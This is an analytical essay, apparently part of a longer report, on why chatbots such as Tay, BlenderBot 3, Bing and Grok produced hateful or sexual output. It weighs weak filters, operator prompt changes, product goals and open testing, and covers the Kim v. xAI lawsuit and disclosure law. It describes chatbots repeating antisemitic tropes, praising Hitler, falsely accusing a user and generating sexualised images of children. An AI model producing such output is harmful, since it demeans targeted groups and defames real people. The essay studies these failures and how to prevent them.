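The table shows which safeguards were missing or failed, but not why. The methods may have been too weak, or they may have protected chatbots against hostile users and bad training data but not against their own operators. Some companies may have wanted a bolder chatbot than a filter would allow. Others may have failed to apply the research to their products, or accepted public failures as a consequence of testing in public.

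Several of these explanations can apply to the same failure, but they predict different patterns. If the methods are too weak, chatbots should fail even when a company uses all of them. If operators' changes cause the failures, they should come soon after a change. If the cause is a company's goals or management, the same companies should fail repeatedly.

### Safeguards that leak

No published safeguard works every time. The best filter in Meta's 2020 tests left 5.6 per cent of replies to hostile users unacceptable, and Llama Guard 4 misses 31 per cent of unsafe English replies in Meta's own tests. For a chatbot with millions of users, even a tiny failure rate means some toxic replies every day, any of which can end up in the news. The Reuters commentary *Facebook teaches early lesson in unbounded AI risk* (2025) argues that attempts to constrain a chatbot will either be insufficient or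 entangle its developer in explosive social disputes.

An insufficient safeguard can still be useful. The same 2020 filter cut unacceptable replies from 45 per cent to 5.6 per cent.

The best evidence that the available methods were too weak would be a company that used all of them and still failed. BlenderBot 3 is the closest case. Meta filtered the chatbot's messages, trained it to recover from offensive remarks and tested it, but it still repeated an antisemitic stereotype within days. However, Meta seems to have left out the classifier for sensitive subjects that its laboratory had built. Too little is known about Zo and Bing to say whether Microsoft used every available method. The relaunched Lee Luda, which had most of the safeguards, caused no comparable scandal.

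Grok's posts of 8 July 2025 do not look like a small, steady leak. According to the senators' letter to Musk, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. If only one reply in 10,000 had contained it, Grok would have had to write

100 / 0.0001 = 1,000,000

replies in that hour. The sample of Grok's replies from spring 2025 works out at about 225 an hour. The true number was higher, but probably not 4,000 times higher.

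A weak filter may still have contributed. A classifier gives the same phrase a similar score each time, so a phrase that gets through once can get through repeatedly, and users copy requests that work. This could explain the coded remarks about Jewish surnames, but not the obscenities and rape stories, most of which even the classifiers of 2020 would have caught.

### Changes made by the operator

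Most published work assumes that the company running a chatbot is trying to prevent toxic output. The paid workers who attacked BlenderBot played hostile users, and the researchers who cleaned training data were worried about what strangers had written on Reddit. Few studies examined what happens when the company itself tells a working chatbot to be less careful.

The table sorts nine public failures by what had happened shortly before each one. It leaves out the February 2025 instruction to Grok to ignore certain sources, because the result was not toxic.

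| What happened shortly before | Failures |
|---|---|
| Launch of a new chatbot or model | Tay, Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3, Bing, Grok 4's "MechaHitler" surname |
| Change to a chatbot already in use | Grok in May 2025, Grok on 8 July 2025 |
| No known change | Zo in 2017, Grok in August 2026 |

Only two of the nine failures followed a change to a running chatbot, including the worst since Tay. Five came soon after a launch, perhaps partly because journalists try hardest to break a chatbot in its first days. The exact timing of the changes in the two Grok cases comes from xAI. The New York Times' replays with different system prompts are independent evidence that instructions could shift Grok's political answers, but not evidence about its other answers.

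Operators' changes explain the failure of safety training better than the failure of filtering. A new instruction can override what a model has learned, but a classifier that checks the finished reply works the same way regardless of who caused the reply. If xAI had such a filter in July, the old instructions would not have switched it off.

The danger was also known. Facebook researchers had shown in 2020 that one "hostile" label could ruin a chatbot's behaviour, and Deshpande and colleagues had done something similar to ChatGPT with two sentences in 2023. Both results were available to xAI. But the literature did not give companies a routine that set out who has to approve a change, which tests the whole system must pass afterwards, and who can stop the release.

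### Products that a filter would restrain

A company can have legitimate reasons to avoid a strict filter. Classifiers wrongly flag harmless text in African American English or by gay people, so a filter can silence the people it is meant to protect. Filters also interrupt ordinary conversation. At the rates in the 2020 tests, adding a sensitive-topic classifier to a service that sends a million replies a day would cause 45,000 extra changes of subject daily, many of them in conversations with people who only wanted to talk about an election or their religion.

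The charge of political slant is harder to settle because somebody has to write the policy and judge the examples, and people disagree about where criticism becomes hatred. The ADL's index counts as failures some anti-Zionist statements that other people would defend. A chatbot trained on the judgments of a few dozen contractors will reflect some of their views. But some complaints of slant are wrong, such as Musk's objection to Grok's accurate answer about political violence.

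Meta's internal rules deliberately allowed text that many filters would block. In August 2025, Reuters described a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta confirmed was authentic. It told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* gives the full account.

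The rules prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". This exception allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document added that its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

Most of the outcry was about other passages, which allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said those examples were erroneous and that the company had removed them. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it did not comment on the example about race or provide the updated document.

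The exception could help a teacher who wants to see a racist argument written out before rebutting it, or a researcher who needs examples to train a classifier, but the rule as reported does not require any such purpose. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race, and distinguished between a platform hosting a user's post and producing the material itself.

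The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) connected the rules with Meta's efforts to answer complaints about "woke AI", for which the company had hired a right-wing activist. The rules are consistent with those efforts, but that does not show that the efforts led to the rules. Reuters did not report when or why Meta wrote the exception.

Meta's researchers had collected the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations and built Llama Guard, so lack of knowledge cannot explain Meta's exception. However, the exception covers text that a user asks for, and no known public failure resulted from it. The exception shows that a company can choose to permit demeaning text, but it is not evidence that such choices caused the scandals.

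xAI's choices are closer to an actual failure. It wanted a chatbot that would make politically incorrect claims and insult users who asked for it. But it also deleted the July posts, apologised for them and announced a block on hate speech, so it evidently didn't want a chatbot that praised Hitler. A narrow filter against praise for genocide, threats and sexual abuse of real people would have left Grok free to mock its users' posts. The wish for a bolder product explains why xAI loosened its instructions much better than it explains why nothing blocked the results.

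### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that few people at the company knew about the risks and that those who did were ignored, as we would expect if research never reached the product. He makes these allegations in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in a California state court on 9 June 2026. SpaceX is a defendant because it acquired xAI that February. Kim claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, and he seeks damages for retaliation and wrongful dismissal.

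Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and was promoted that December to lead its research tools. He says he complained the same month that safety was understaffed and poorly supported. Around June 2025, he began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. He alleges that he warned his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, that the model was biased, and that Ba resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4 around July. According to Kim, Ba had said that "AI safety is useless".

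Kim moved to the safety team full-time after the July posts. He says he sent the legal department a report on discrimination in August and briefed Musk on 12 September. He says Musk told the meeting that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models. Ba dismissed Kim three days later, in the week Kim planned to demonstrate his findings to the company's leaders. Kim says most of the safety team left afterwards.

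He also disputes xAI's explanation for 8 July. xAI blamed a software update, while Kim blames "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to correct a supposed bias, which he says xAI used instead of fixing the model's training. xAI also identified instructions as the cause, but the two accounts differ over whether anyone intended those instructions to be active. The complaint neither quotes nor dates the instructions, so it doesn't establish which account is right.

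No court has tested these claims. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reported that neither xAI nor SpaceX had immediately responded to requests for comment. The latest reports, from October 2026, mention no ruling or formal answer from the companies.

Kim and a company witness testified before New York City Council on 16 October. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reported Kim's statement that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time there. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages government affairs for the merged company, SpaceXAI, testified under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal and his allegations. Her testimony therefore neither confirmed nor denied the allegations. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin,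 told journalists afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying.

The company had also been more reluctant than its competitors to testify before the New York City Council. *These firms owe it to the public* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath at a hearing on 5 October, while the council subpoenaed SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI missed that hearing but testified later (CBS News, *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, 2026). Reluctance to answer a city council is weak evidence of how a company tests its chatbot, however. *Unable to produce answers to basic questions* (The Riverdale Press, 2026) quotes Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, complaining that AI companies in general could not answer basic questions about safeguards and whistleblower protection.

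If Kim's account is accurate, it supports the view that xAI ignored employees who knew about the problem. But most of his warnings concerned bombs and biological weapons. He began studying bias only about a month before the July posts, and he does not claim to have tested the software update that xAI blamed for them. Ba's alleged resistance concerned Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after those posts. Kim also has a financial interest in the case. He now heads the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, so Hendrycks, his most important supporting witness, is not independent of him.

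Other companies' failures show that employing researchers is not enough. Microsoft had a large research division when it launched Tay, and it also employed XiaoIce's developers. If Microsoft failed to use what XiaoIce's team knew about screening replies, the problem was communication between teams. Meta's laboratory built and released BlenderBot 3 itself, so it could apply its research directly, but the chatbot still failed.

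### Failure as the price of open testing

Joelle Pineau of Meta defended BlenderBot 3's offensive replies as a painful but necessary part of public research. Her argument is a serious one when users know they are taking part in an experiment and other researchers can learn from the results. Meta warned its users and later published conversations that had helped its researchers improve the chatbot.

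A company that accepts failures as part of research should limit who can use the chatbot, record and publish what goes wrong, and avoid repeating it. Meta's handling of BlenderBot 3 mostly met this standard. Microsoft's handling of Tay met it less well, because Microsoft called Tay an experiment but never published its design or the oversight that caused the failure. Bing's limited release also resembled a trial, and Microsoft shortened conversations within ten days.

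Grok does not fit this pattern, because xAI connected it to a large social network and offered it as a product, where its replies could harm people who had never used it. It wrongly accused one account owner, who had not agreed to anything, of celebrating children's deaths. xAI did publish Grok's system prompts, and it explained the July failure in more detail than Microsoft had explained Tay's. But it has not released the replies or the tests, and Grok later failed with user profiles in a way already familiar from Tay ten years earlier.

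Public testing is also less necessary than it was in 2022. A company with an established chatbot can run a new version on recent messages without sending the replies to anyone, then have people and classifiers compare those replies with the old version's. This could have exposed a chatbot that answered ordinary threads with Nazi slogans, but it can't replace every public test because it doesn't show how users react to the new replies.

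### The same companies, and the chatbots that never made the news

Of the nine failures in the table, xAI had four, Microsoft had three, and Meta and Scatter Lab had one each. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence that something about particular companies causes failures. If nine failures were distributed at random among four equally careful companies, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would have four or more.

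Timing is more suggestive, because all four cases since the start of 2025 were xAI's and occurred within about 15 months, while many other companies ran chatbots with far more users than BlenderBot 3 ever had. Grok has also failed with images. Menin told the October hearing that she had used it to make a sexualised picture of herself within seconds. Still, the nine are well-known cases rather than a complete record, and Grok's failures are unusually easy to notice because it posts its replies publicly, whereas a hateful reply in a private chat becomes known only if the user shares it.

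The larger difficulty is that newspapers report chatbot failures but not chatbots that run without incident. Suppose 100 companies each run a chatbot with every safeguard and four fail in public, while ten companies each run one without safeguards and five fail. Newspapers would report four failures with safeguards and five without, so the safeguards would look nearly useless, even though the failure rate was 4 per cent with them and 50 per cent without.

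Nobody has real values for these figures. Even the relaunched Lee Luda, a rare case in which outsiders know what the company changed, received less press attention than the original. Counting incidents doesn't provide the figures either. The OECD's *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, was generated from news coverage of Kim's suit and treats Grok's older offensive output as the harm. A chatbot with one scandal and three lawsuits could therefore appear in the monitor more often than one that insults people daily without press coverage.

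To compare companies fairly, researchers would need the number of replies each chatbot sends, the share of a random sample of those replies that independent raters find toxic, and the safeguards in place at the time. A list of every public chatbot above a certain size would also help, because it would include chatbots with no failures to report.

### What developers have to disclose

A company that changes its chatbot's instructions and gets hateful replies will often have no duty to tell anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Rewriting a system prompt would probably not require a report. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law defines such incidents in terms of death,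 injury or catastrophic risk, so Grok's posts of 8 July would not have qualified. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

Kim's lawyers cite a different California provision, which says that AI should not discriminate on grounds such as race or religion. The passage they quote states a principle and does not require anyone to report a failure.

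European law comes closer to covering hateful text. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess risks, such as the spread of illegal content, every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Holocaust denial and incitement to hatred are crimes in many member states, so X's duties probably cover some of what Grok posted in July. But much toxic text is legal, including most personal insults and many stereotypes. The act applies to platforms and search engines, so it fits Grok's public posts on X better than the same words in a private chatbot conversation.

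The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, so a regulator could argue that some discriminatory output qualifies, though an offensive reply alone would not. Such duties also depend on developers reporting honestly. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a Grok programming model to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Musk intervened.

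A fraud case shows how regulators enforce the platform rules. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticises Meta for failing to study the particular tactics of scam advertisers and for leaving a known risk largely unchanged through four annual assessments. By the same reasoning, regulators would ask whether a chatbot's operator had studied known attacks and learned from earlier failures. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, but enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings in December 2026, while Grok's old instructions were active for about 16 hours.

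X is already in court over this law. The Commission fined it 120 million euros in late 2025 after a two-year investigation, partly over its blue checkmarks, and X is trying to have the fine annulled. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government had formally backed the challenge in September. The case does not concern Grok's replies, but its outcome may affect how firmly the Commission pursues them.

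The Commission is also investigating Grok over images. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X users had Grok alter photographs of real people in late 2025 and early 2026, producing at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Vergnolle argues that the act's risk-assessment rules should have helped prevent this, and doubts that regulators will manage more contested kinds of harm if they fail here. Hateful text is one such harm, since much of it is close to the limit of what is legal.

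Companies' own rules on what their chatbots may say remain mostly private. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* (2025), Senator Edward Markey asked Meta for its content standards, which the company had not published. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how to expect these systems to behave. Publishing the rules would let outsiders tell whether a company permits a particular reply or its safeguards missed it.

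### Records that would decide between the explanations

Companies could settle much of this argument with records they probably already have. The most basic is a change log, recording when each change was made to the model, system prompt, surrounding software or filter threshold, and who approved it. It should include the complete text the model received before and after each change. For 8 July, the log would show when each instruction took effect and whether anyone had loosened a filter.

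Test results from before a release would show what the company knew. The senators asked xAI for these results in July 2025. If thorough tests found no problems, that would suggest the available tests were too weak. If the tests did find problems, that would suggest managers chose to release the chatbot anyway.

The third record is a set of replays, in which an engineer reruns the threads that led to the worst replies, changing one thing at a time. In an invented example, the original model gives hateful replies to 60 of 200 threads with the old instructions and to two without them, so the instructions are the main cause. If another company's model gives hateful replies to only five of the same threads with the old instructions, the original model's training was also unusually weak. If it gives hateful replies to 55, training like that company's would not have helped much. The engineer should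 run each thread several times, since replies vary, and should switch off any outside filter when comparing the models.

| Finding in the records | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| All safeguards active, thorough tests clean, hateful replies anyway | The methods were too weak |
| Replies turn hateful right after a change, and replays without it are clean | The operator's change caused the failure |
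| Managers loosened a filter or accepted bad test results to keep the chatbot provocative | The company wanted a product that the safeguards would restrain |
| Staff proposed known safeguards or tests, and nobody carried them out | Research did not reach the product |
| A written trial plan with limits on access, expected failures and a date for publishing results | The company accepted failures as part of open testing |

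Kim's suit could make some of these records public. He has asked for a jury trial, and his lawyers could seek his August 2025 report and the results of the study he began in June. The study's results matter most because they could show whether xAI had evidence of the bias before 8 July. If the parties settle, the public may never see these records.
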